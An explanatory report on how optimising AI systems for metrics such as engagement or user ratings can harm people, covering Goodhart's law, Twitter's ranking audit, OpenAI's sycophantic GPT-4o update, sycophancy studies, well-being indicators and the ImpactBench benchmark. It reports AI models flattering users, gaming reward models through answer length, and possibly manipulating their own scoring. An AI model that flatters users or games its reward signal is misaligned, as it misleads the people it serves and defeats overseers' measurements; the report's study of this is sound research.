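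Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where anyone has checked the metric. Perhaps the office's old chats lasted between five and twenty minutes, and claimants understood more after the shorter ones. A chatbot trained to keep chats short may end up at thirty seconds, a length the old records don't cover. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings may predict damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane.

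Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, few follow-up calls from claimants can be a sign of a good office, because clear decision letters leave little to ask about. But an office can also reduce calls by hiding its phone number, which doesn't make its letters clearer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score answers by length. A language model trained on that score will then write longer answers that are no better.

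Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims knows what the metric is and exploits it. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a supplier whose fee depends on star ratings could have the chatbot ask for a rating only after good news. The AI system can also be the adversary. The models in the 2022 work on reward models were too weak to manipulate their own scoring, and the work warns against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

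### When the metric leaves something out

Those mechanisms can spoil even a metric that tries to cover everything people care about. Most metrics don't try. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens then in a simple model. People care about *L* attributes of the world, and a machine receives a proxy score that depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They assume that:

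- true value rises with every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so that past some point one can rise only if another falls;
- each attribute has a minimum;
- the proxy rises with each attribute it includes, and nobody changes it;
- the machine keeps improving the proxy until it can go no further.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts towards the score. This would raise the score, so the state could not have been final.

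Now suppose the benefits office has ten units of effort to split between speed, *x*, and attention to the individual claimant, *y*, and that the true value of its service is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The managers' dashboard shows only *x*.

| Speed (*x*), the score | Attention (*y*) | True value (√*x* + √*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
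| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The office begins slow and attentive. Moving to an even split, (5, 5), helps claimants, and the dashboard rightly shows progress. After that, the loss of attention outweighs each gain in speed. At (8, 2) true value is back where it started, and at (10, 0) it is a quarter below that, while the office's score has risen fivefold. The dashboard doesn't show when true value begins to fall. A consultant who evaluated the policy at (5, 5) would have correctly reported that it was working.

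The loss stops at 3.16 here because attention can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. Diminishing returns like those in the table usually satisfy the first condition.

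The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise towards 7.07 each, and the total is 14.1 if the other two fall to zero. In the simulation, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers scored.

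Real organisations depart from these assumptions, mostly in ways that soften the result. Speed and attention don't always compete, since software that fills in forms can free a caseworker to listen. Managers also stop well short of the maximum and change targets when complaints pile up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that changing targets can lead to a good outcome if people keep switching the proxy to whichever attributes matter most at that moment, and if the machine neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can react. In the office, that means rewarding speed at (2, 8), where a little more speed is worth twice as much as a little more attention, and stopping at (5, 5), where they are worth the same. Managers would still need to know how much attention claimants were getting, which the dashboard doesn't show.

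### Ranking tweets by engagement

Social media feeds are useful for studying this kind of trade-off because moving one tweet to the top pushes another down. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the ranking that February with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person and hid them. The team also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because the chronological list already reflected whom they had chosen to follow, any difference between the lists came from the ranking.

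Milli and colleagues report the differences between the algorithm's picks and chronological tweets in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side (0.24). They made readers angrier (0.27) and left them feeling worse about the other side (0.17), though also a little happier (0.12). When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall (0.06), but they liked its political picks less than the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Time spent was therefore a passable guide to what users said they wanted in general but a bad one for political tweets.

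The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues point to experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between supporters of different parties, so the bad feeling may wear off. But an experiment that changes only some users' feeds cannot detect whether the ranking has led everybody to write angrier posts.

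### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, but began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it gave users unjustified agreement or praise. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

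OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the sycophancy because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

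OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. Scores on its test sets looked good, and users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results, launched the model anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good.

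OpenAI published no measurements and described its explanation as an early assessment. Several changes went out together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is much clearer why the A/B test missed the problem, because the test measured whether users liked the new model, and they did. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an optional chatbot mode trained for long-term well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of preference-based training, because raters judge a reply before anyone knows its consequences.

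### Sycophancy and willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery from AI changes how people treat each other. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had ruled that they had, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

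The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to mean 49 percentage points rather than 49 per cent. On general advice questions people endorsed the action in 39 per cent of cases, and the chart plots each model's distance from that rate. The affirmation rate also covers only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model left 885 of 3,027 advice questions. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), dates the tests to between March and August 2025 and lists the models, which include GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models have since had several successors.

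Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

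After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants in those disputes wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and people who had talked to the approving version in the live chats were 13 per cent more willing to come back for similar advice. A developer who chose between the two versions based on ratings or expected return visits would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

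How bad this is depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes the crowd had ruled against the participant, but the live chats dealt with deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some of those people may have had nothing to apologise for. The "dependence" in the title refers only to an intention stated after a single conversation. The study also compared an approving AI with a condemning one, and condemnation may have made people contrite, which would account for part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

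Follow-up work by an overlapping team included a neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that split 1,364 people into four groups, with a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as before, and their intellectual humility was no different. In another of the paper's studies, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

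A supplementary study by the same team, with 1,099 participants, bears more directly on the *Science* paper. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that some of the original effect came from the disapproving AI, though it is not a failed replication, because blame is a different outcome from willingness to apologise. The evidence that people prefer sycophantic AI has held up better than the evidence that it harms them, and so far the harm looks real but modest.

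Warning users about sycophancy may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people the same sycophantic chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because with the strongest warning the drop in feeling right could have been as large as 0.20, above the 0.15 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Since everyone used a sycophantic model, the experiment can't show how large the original harm was. It does show that users' trust in a system can fall while its influence on them hardly changes, which is a problem for anyone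 who relies on trust ratings to detect harm.

### Value capture

In all these cases people kept their goals, but the metric became a worse measure of them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different failure, which he calls value capture. Someone whose values are rich, subtle and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number. This simplified version gradually takes over her reasoning and motives. Nguyen's examples include people who buy a step counter for their health and end up caring about steps, and academics who go into research out of curiosity and come to care about citation counts.

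A caseworker at the benefits office has undergone value capture once he goes home pleased that he closed forty claims and no longer wonders how the forty claimants are doing. If he rushes claims to earn a bonus but still knows that he is short-changing people, his values have not been captured. Value capture is harder to correct than an ordinary Goodhart problem because people no longer have a separate standard by which to judge the metric. OpenAI's testers could sense that something was wrong with GPT-4o because they still had their own idea of a good answer. If everyone at the company had come to think that a good answer is one that gets a thumbs-up, nobody would have felt uneasy.

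Nguyen compares metrics with the points in a game. Players care intensely about points for an evening and then put the game away, but workers live with a metric for years. Institutions also design metrics to compare thousands of people, which requires ignoring much of what is particular to each person. A goal adopted from such a metric is therefore unlikely to fit someone's own life well.

An external metric can also improve a person's values. A step counter gets some people walking who otherwise wouldn't, and a caseworker who prides himself on being thorough may learn from a dashboard that his claimants wait nine weeks for their money. Nguyen argues from examples and does not estimate how common value capture is. It is hard for an observer to detect, since a researcher who chases benchmark scores may believe in them or just want to get published.

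### Wider measures are proxies too

A defender of narrow metrics can object that a well-being score is also a proxy, so the same problems apply to it. The evidence partly supports this. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true value eventually fell even when community well-being was one of the two scored attributes. "I felt understood" could easily be an item in a well-being questionnaire, and in the three-week trial the sycophantic AI was rated higher on it than both of the others. Training a chatbot to raise that rating would probably produce another sycophantic one.

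Milli and colleagues found a similar problem when they re-ranked each person's tweets by what the person said they wanted to see. The new ranking showed less anger and partisan hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as under Twitter's ranking. The team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they could not tell whether people would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents. Facebook had already moved beyond simple engagement in 2018, when it began to favour "meaningful" interactions between users.

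Even a small error in a metric can cause a large problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a theoretical case in which a score gives a little credit for a step towards the goal, and the best strategy is then to stay at that step forever. If an office rewarded its chatbot a little for each completed appeal form, as well as for each successful appeal, the chatbot might keep claimants filling in forms indefinitely.

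Nobody should therefore expect a well-being measure to stay reliable under unlimited optimisation, but some proxies are better than others. Suppose the benefits office scores attention as well as speed but gives attention only half its proper weight, so that the score is √*x* + ½√*y*. The highest score is now at (8, 2), where true value is 4.24, no better than at the start but much better than the 3.16 the office gets by leaving attention out. This calculation assumes that the office can measure attention. If the chatbot can raise its attention score by repeating the claimant's name, the advantage may disappear.

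The damage done by optimising a metric also depends on how wrong the metric can be, and how often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the metric further becomes useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how common very large gaps between metric and goal are. If they are common enough, the highest scores will come mostly from cases where the metric is badly wrong. This sometimes favours a narrow metric over a broader one. A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, whereas a rating of how respected claimants feel can be high even when a chatbot has talked them out of valid claims.

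How strongly a metric is optimised also matters. Milli and colleagues' survey could expose a fault in Twitter's ranking partly because Twitter was not using the survey to rank tweets. An office could similarly train its chatbot on one set of measures and keep another, such as interviews with refused claimants, only for checking. Using a measure for checking still puts some optimisation pressure on it. If OpenAI launches only models that pass its sycophancy test, it selects for models that do well on the test, and over enough launches some will pass because of what the test misses.

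## What well-being indicators have been proposed for AI?

Most of the well-being indicators proposed for AI come from national statistics. Economists and statisticians have spent decades looking for ways to judge a country by more than its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces. People who want to judge AI systems more broadly have borrowed their survey questions and dashboards, and face the same disagreement about whether to combine the indicators into a single score.

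### Progress beyond GDP

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) quotes an early warning from Simon Kuznets, one of the architects of national accounting, that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its income. In 2009 a commission chaired by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to shift their emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's well-being. In 2011 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced a framework that covers eleven dimensions of present well-being, such as health, housing and social connections, and the resources that will support well-being in future. The framework presents these measures as a dashboard and does not combine them into an official overall score.

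Bhutan combines its well-being indicators into one number, the Gross National Happiness index. Surveyors ask people about nine domains, including health, time use and community life, and each indicator has a level that counts as enough. A person who has enough in about two-thirds of the indicators, by weight, counts as happy. To calculate the index, the share of people who are not yet happy is multiplied by the average share of indicators on which they fall short, and the result is subtracted from 1. In 2010 these shares were 59.1 and 43.4 per cent, so the index was 1 − 0.591 × 0.434 = 0.74. The index can rise only if something improves for people who are not yet happy.

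The High-Level Expert Group, which the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2025, proposes 31 indicators in four parts: foundational principles such as peace and human rights, current well-being, equity, and sustainability and resilience. One reason it gives for the work is AI, which may speed up productivity growth but also bring mass unemployment and new weapons, so judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic". The group also holds that nobody can meaningfully reduce torture or extrajudicial killing to a metric.

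In *YK:n pääsihteerin tilaama raportti*, an article for Statistics Finland, Hoffren writes that the group could not agree on a single aggregate measure. Governments have not agreed either. According to a United Nations log of the process (2026), some want no headline number, some want a few and others want one composite index. As of 10 November 2026, they had yet to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Some countries already have their own long lists of measures. Britain publishes 59 measures each year and seven headline measures each quarter, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026).

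### Output and well-being can come apart

There is a reasonable case for continuing to use output as the measure, because the expert group itself credits growth with helping to pay for the schools and health systems that lengthened lives, and well-being might rise if AI makes countries much richer. Research on work gives good reason to doubt that this will happen automatically. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales et al., 2026) reviews studies of people who have no paid job or could afford not to have one, including unemployed people, retirees and lottery winners.

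Unemployed people and retirees make the most useful comparison, because neither group does the paid work that GDP counts. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income can explain, and the damage grows the longer people are out of work. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in the first year and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Retirees mostly do well. In large American surveys, over 90 per cent of them are satisfied with their lives, and in one study that followed people through retirement, well-being barely changed for about 70 per cent.

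Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced out of work, and their well-being declines much as unemployed people's does. Social expectations also matter, since unemployed people can become happier on reaching retirement age even though their income and routine haven't changed. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, so people evidently get something from a job besides the pay. The psychologist Marie Jahoda listed these other benefits as time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose.

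Suppose two benefits offices each use AI to cut a hundred jobs and then settle the same number of claims. One offers generous terms to volunteers, and the other dismisses people by email. The review suggests that the second office has done far more harm, which a count of settled claims would not show. Evaluators also need to ask the right question to detect that harm. Some research finds that unemployed people's day-to-day mood is about the same as employed people's, because they have more leisure, but that they are much less satisfied with their lives. A survey about yesterday's feelings could therefore miss most of the damage.

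The review is selective rather than systematic, and all the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. Retirees also differ from unemployed people in age, savings and past careers, so choice can't account for the whole gap. The evidence that output misses something important is strong, but it is a much weaker guide to a future in which AI has taken most jobs, because the unemployed people in these studies lived among neighbours who still had jobs.

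### IEEE 7010, a dashboard for one AI system

A national dashboard is of little use to the benefits office, since the effect of one chatbot would be too small to detect in a national average. The IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes technical standards, tried to apply the same indicators to a single product. Its standard, IEEE 7010-2020, came out on 1 May 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe it as the first international standard on AI's implications for well-being. They helped to write the standard, so their account of its benefits is partly advocacy. The core of the standard is a well-being impact assessment with five activities.

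The first is to work out whom the system affects. Staff first discuss five questions among themselves: what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including unintended users), who else it might affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. They then interview the people affected or hold focus groups with them. For the benefits office, these people are claimants and caseworkers, but also advice charities, claimants' children and landlords awaiting rent.

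The second activity is to build a dashboard of indicators. The standard sorts them into twelve domains: satisfaction with life, affect (everyday feelings), psychological well-being, health, education, work, economy, community, culture, government, environment and human settlements. (Schiff and colleagues omit satisfaction with life when they describe the dashboard, but include it in their recommendations.) The office records each indicator's source and domain, the reason for choosing it, and any changes to it. Established indicators are preferable because researchers have already tested them, but many describe whole countries and need adapting. The invented dashboard below covers six of the domains. Its first two rows use standard questions from Britain's national statistics office.

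| Domain | Indicator | Source of data | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" (0–10) | Survey of claimants | None |
| Affect | "Overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?" (0–10) | Survey a week after the decision | Timed to the decision |
| Economy | Share behind with the rent after three months | Survey, or landlords' records with consent | Claimants instead of all tenants |
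| Human settlements | Share who lose their home within six months | Council records, with consent | Claimants instead of all residents |
| Government | Trust in the benefits office (0–10) | Survey of claimants | "This office" replaces "the government" |
| Work | Caseworkers' say over their own decisions | Staff survey | Questions about the AI system added |

The office could borrow from an existing survey for the last row. OECD's *Measuring business impacts on people's well-being and sustainability* describes one that any company can use with its employees. Employees at one Japanese company reported very high emotional and physical demands alongside high job security and autonomy, a mixture that an average satisfaction score would hide.

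The third activity is to plan and carry out data collection. The office needs figures from before the system starts, later figures from the same kinds of people, and figures from similar people who don't use it. Suppose claimants rate their lives at 5.8 out of 10 before the chatbot arrives and 5.5 a year later. This looks like harm. But if similar claimants at an office without a chatbot went from 5.9 to 5.3 over the same year, perhaps because rents rose, then the estimated effect of the chatbot is

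(5.5 − 5.8) − (5.3 − 5.9) = +0.3

The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The office also needs about 1,400 replies per sample for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this size, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and each of the four averages comes from a separate sample. Schiff and colleagues accept that linking a change in well-being to a particular product is hard, but see this as a reason to improve the method rather than abandon it.

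In the fourth activity the office analyses the data and uses the results to improve the system. The standard leaves most of the details open, so if the office found a rise in anxiety, it would have to decide whether to rewrite the refusal message, bring back a phone line or switch the chatbot off. In the fifth activity the office repeats the whole process, correcting the dashboard as it learns which indicators were useless and which effects nobody had expected.

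All this requires personal data, some of it sensitive. A claimant who has just lost her benefit may well suspect that the office will use her answers about anxiety and rent against her, and so say nothing or say only what she thinks is safe. The standard mentions data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR but is not itself a data-protection standard.

IEEE 7010 is voluntary. IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which is stronger than a guide but weaker than a full standard with mandatory requirements. A government could make it a condition of a contract, and a company might cite it in court as evidence of good faith. An organisation that follows it produces a set of separate figures and an account of what it did about them, but no overall score.

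There is very little evidence that anyone has used IEEE 7010. In 2020, Schiff and colleagues had only hypothetical case studies, on autonomous vehicles and healthcare robots. Six years later, the standard's entry in the OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *IEEE 7010-2020*, still had no use cases. IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active, with no current projects in the group that wrote it. IEEE authorised a follow-up on applying the standard to corporate sustainability goals, partly to validate it through wider use. Companies may be using the standard privately, since they don't have to report to the OECD's catalogue. But without a published case, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard's five activities make an AI system better for people, or what they cost.

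### Stray's community metrics

An organisation can complete a well-being assessment and still reward its managers for speed. To address this problem, Jonathan Stray proposes in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) that a company identify the community its system affects and choose a useful metric with that community's help. The company then uses the metric as a target for managers, an objective for the algorithm, or both, monitors the results, and adapts. The metric can be quite narrow, as in Stray's example of a shopping site that takes account of the carbon footprint of what people buy.

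*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an essay on the same idea. The essay suggests that a gig-work platform could distribute jobs so that the incomes of people who depend on it fluctuate less. Income fluctuation is easy to compute from the platform's own records and plainly matters to the workers. The essay also recommends that companies regularly revise such proxies in consultation with users, which would help against Goodhart's law if the revisions came fast enough.

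Stray describes two real cases, both from large platforms. YouTube began using satisfaction surveys in its recommendations around 2015, and Facebook used panels of users to decide which interactions were "meaningful" before it changed its feed. These cases show that a company can build such measures into a system with billions of users, but not that the users were better off. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook documents in which company researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, because angry comments counted as meaningful interaction.

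My Wellness Check, a smaller project described in *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023), may be closer to what Stray had in mind. A university community helped to design it during the COVID-19 pandemic to assess the well-being needs of students and staff, and the results guided action by the community. The system's whole purpose was to find out how people were, whereas a benefits office has other purposes and would have to decide how many claims per hour to give up for a better well-being score. *Positive AI* (2023) supports optimising for well-being but lists as open questions whether existing metrics are sufficient and what would happen if companies optimised for them.

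### Return on Flourishing

Finance directors are used to comparing projects by return on investment. In August 2026 Ruan and colleagues proposed a similar ratio for well-being, Return on Flourishing:

RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

Here Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* is the resources invested. *F* is a weighted sum of six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The weights add to 1 and represent society's priorities. Each dimension combines survey answers with other records, such as sickness absence. Ruan and colleagues warn that some of these records are ambiguous. For example, more visits to a support service could mean people are doing worse or that access to help has improved.

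Suppose the benefits office scores each dimension from 0 to 10 and gives all six equal weight. After a year with the chatbot, claimants' financial well-being has risen by 1.2 points because money arrives sooner, their relational well-being has fallen by 0.6, and the other four dimensions haven't changed. Flourishing has therefore risen by (1.2 − 0.6) / 6 = 0.1 points per claimant, or 2,000 points across 20,000 claimants. If the chatbot cost £1 million, the office has paid £500 per point.

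The calculation assumes that a point of financial security and a point of companionship count equally, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. It also assumes that the chatbot caused the change. The formula subtracts last year's score from this year's, but Ruan and colleagues say that this year's score should be compared with what it would have been without the chatbot. If financial well-being would have risen by 0.9 points anyway, the chatbot's contribution is (0.3 − 0.6) / 6, or −0.05 points per claimant, and the return is negative.

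Ratios also favour small, cheap projects. If a clearer refusal letter costs £10,000 and produces 100 points, it costs £100 a point and easily beats the chatbot, though it does a twentieth as much good. Offices often buy AI to save money, so *C* has to count what the office spent without subtracting the savings. If *C* meant net cost, a chatbot that saved £1 million and made claimants worse off would show a positive return, because the top and bottom of the ratio would both be negative.

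Ruan and colleagues do not want anyone to decide by the ratio alone. They would normally approve an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

- its return is positive compared with what would have happened without it;
- no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance;
- no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time spans;
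- no feasible alternative would do better.

Under these rules, the chatbot could fail on relational well-being alone, whatever its return. In a similar example, they imagine a company that introduces AI across 2,000 jobs over twelve months. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the system, perhaps with job guarantees and a share of the gains for staff, and test it again before expanding it.

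The conditions make the proposal much more sensible, but they also mean that the outcome depends mostly on who sets the thresholds and decides which losses are unacceptable, rather than on the number. Ruan and colleagues say the deploying organisation should not make these choices alone. They have not tried the measure in the field or calibrated the weights, so its practical value is unknown. The UK Treasury already has a simpler unit, the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a ten-point scale for one person for one year. It needs only one survey question, but as Ruan and colleagues point out, a single answer can't show which part of someone's life got worse.

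*The Human Utility Factor* (2026), from the previous month, avoids surveying each user by working from hours. Its well-being component is

*W* = (family time after / family time before)^μ × (rest after / rest before)^ν

where the exponents μ and ν express how strongly well-being responds to each kind of time. If someone has 14 hours of each per week, automation frees 7 hours, she divides them equally, and both exponents are 0.5, then *W* is 1.25. Any saved hour that goes to family or rest raises *W* by construction, so this component can never reveal that the extra time left somebody worse off. A separate component deals with whether people can afford the free time. That helps, but the unemployed people in Chan and colleagues' review had plenty of free time, and lost income explained only part of their unhappiness.

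### Official assessments

Public bodies have mostly proposed questions rather than scores. The European Commission's 2020 Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a voluntary self-assessment checklist for organisations. It has seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The well-being questions cover the environment, work and skills, and society and democracy, but not matters such as users' sleep or ability to pay rent. The result is mainly a narrative, although the online version also includes a chart of how well the organisation believes it meets each requirement.

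Critics of such lists worry about box-ticking, where staff answer the questions and conclude that the system is ethical. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course built around ALTAI partly in response to this worry. Groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case, debating which problems are serious and choosing measures to address them. In early trials, participants had trouble matching problems to requirements. Concern about an employer profiling its workers' behaviour could come under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, depending on the case and on who is judging. This ambiguity does no harm in a discussion, but it makes completed checklists from different offices hard to compare.

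UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for officials who buy AI systems. The officials answer questions about who could gain or lose from the system and how the supplier has addressed the principles in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. This assessment too produces a narrative, and neither it nor the recommendation is legally binding. It is useful to the benefits office because it takes place before the contract is signed, when the office has most influence over the supplier.

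In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, its own method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the system's context to decide whether it needs a full assessment, and consult the people it may affect. They then judge each possible harm by its likelihood and by how grave, widespread and reversible it would be, and write a plan to reduce it. Reversibility matters a great deal at the benefits office, which can pay arrears on a late claim but can't give a family back the flat it lost in the meantime. Assessors may grade the risks, but they produce a reasoned judgement and a plan. HUDERIA is guidance. Countries that ratify the Council's convention on AI must assess such risks, but they can choose another method.

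The EU's AI Act goes further and makes assessment a legal duty. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. Banks must do the same before they first use AI to score people's credit, as must insurers before they first use it to price life and health cover. Using AI to decide who is eligible for public benefits counts as high-risk, so the duty would apply to the benefits office if it were in the EU. The office would have to describe how and how often it would use the system, which groups the system might affect, the specific risks to them, how people would oversee the system, and what the office would do if things went wrong, including how claimants could complain. It would then have to notify the national authority of the results.

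The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 27 protects claimants in a way that a voluntary dashboard can't, because the office must comply even when money is short. But it only requires the office to forecast harm and update the forecast if the facts it relied on change. The office doesn't have to measure what actually happened, so it could comply fully without ever asking claimants how they were doing. IEEE 7010 includes baselines, comparison groups and repeated surveys, but no law requires them.

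## Can a benchmark show whether a chatbot is good for people?

A benchmark can show how a chatbot behaves in test conversations, but it can't yet show whether that behaviour improves anyone's life. An organisation like the benefits office may still want a benchmark, because surveying claimants takes months, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

### How ImpactBench works

In October 2026, a team led by MIT researchers released ImpactBench, one of the most extensive attempts to answer this question. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark made up of small units called metrics. Each metric pairs one observable behaviour with a judgement about whether that behaviour is good or bad for the user. A model passes a positive metric by showing the good behaviour and a negative metric by avoiding the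 bad one.

The team took its metrics from 26 benchmarks. Some already existed, such as HumanAgencyBench, which tests whether assistants support people's agency, and outside experts submitted others. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, and researchers checked them against their sources and revised, merged or dropped them. This left 809 metrics, 460 positive and 349 negative.

GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote three situations for each metric, each with a version for a teenager and one for an adult. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in conversations of up to six turns, with instructions to push the other model towards failing. Ten models went through every scenario once, for a total of 48,540 conversations (809 metrics × 6 scenarios × 10 models). The team wanted several turns because a problem may not show in a single reply. In earlier research they cite, 15 leading models did about 39 per cent worse on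 average when they received the same instructions over several messages instead of one.

Finally, GPT-5.6 Luna, the LLM judge, checked each conversation for the behaviour. The judge's instructions did not indicate whether the team counted the behaviour as good or bad. Luna was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second. It could have scored its own conversations too leniently, so a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

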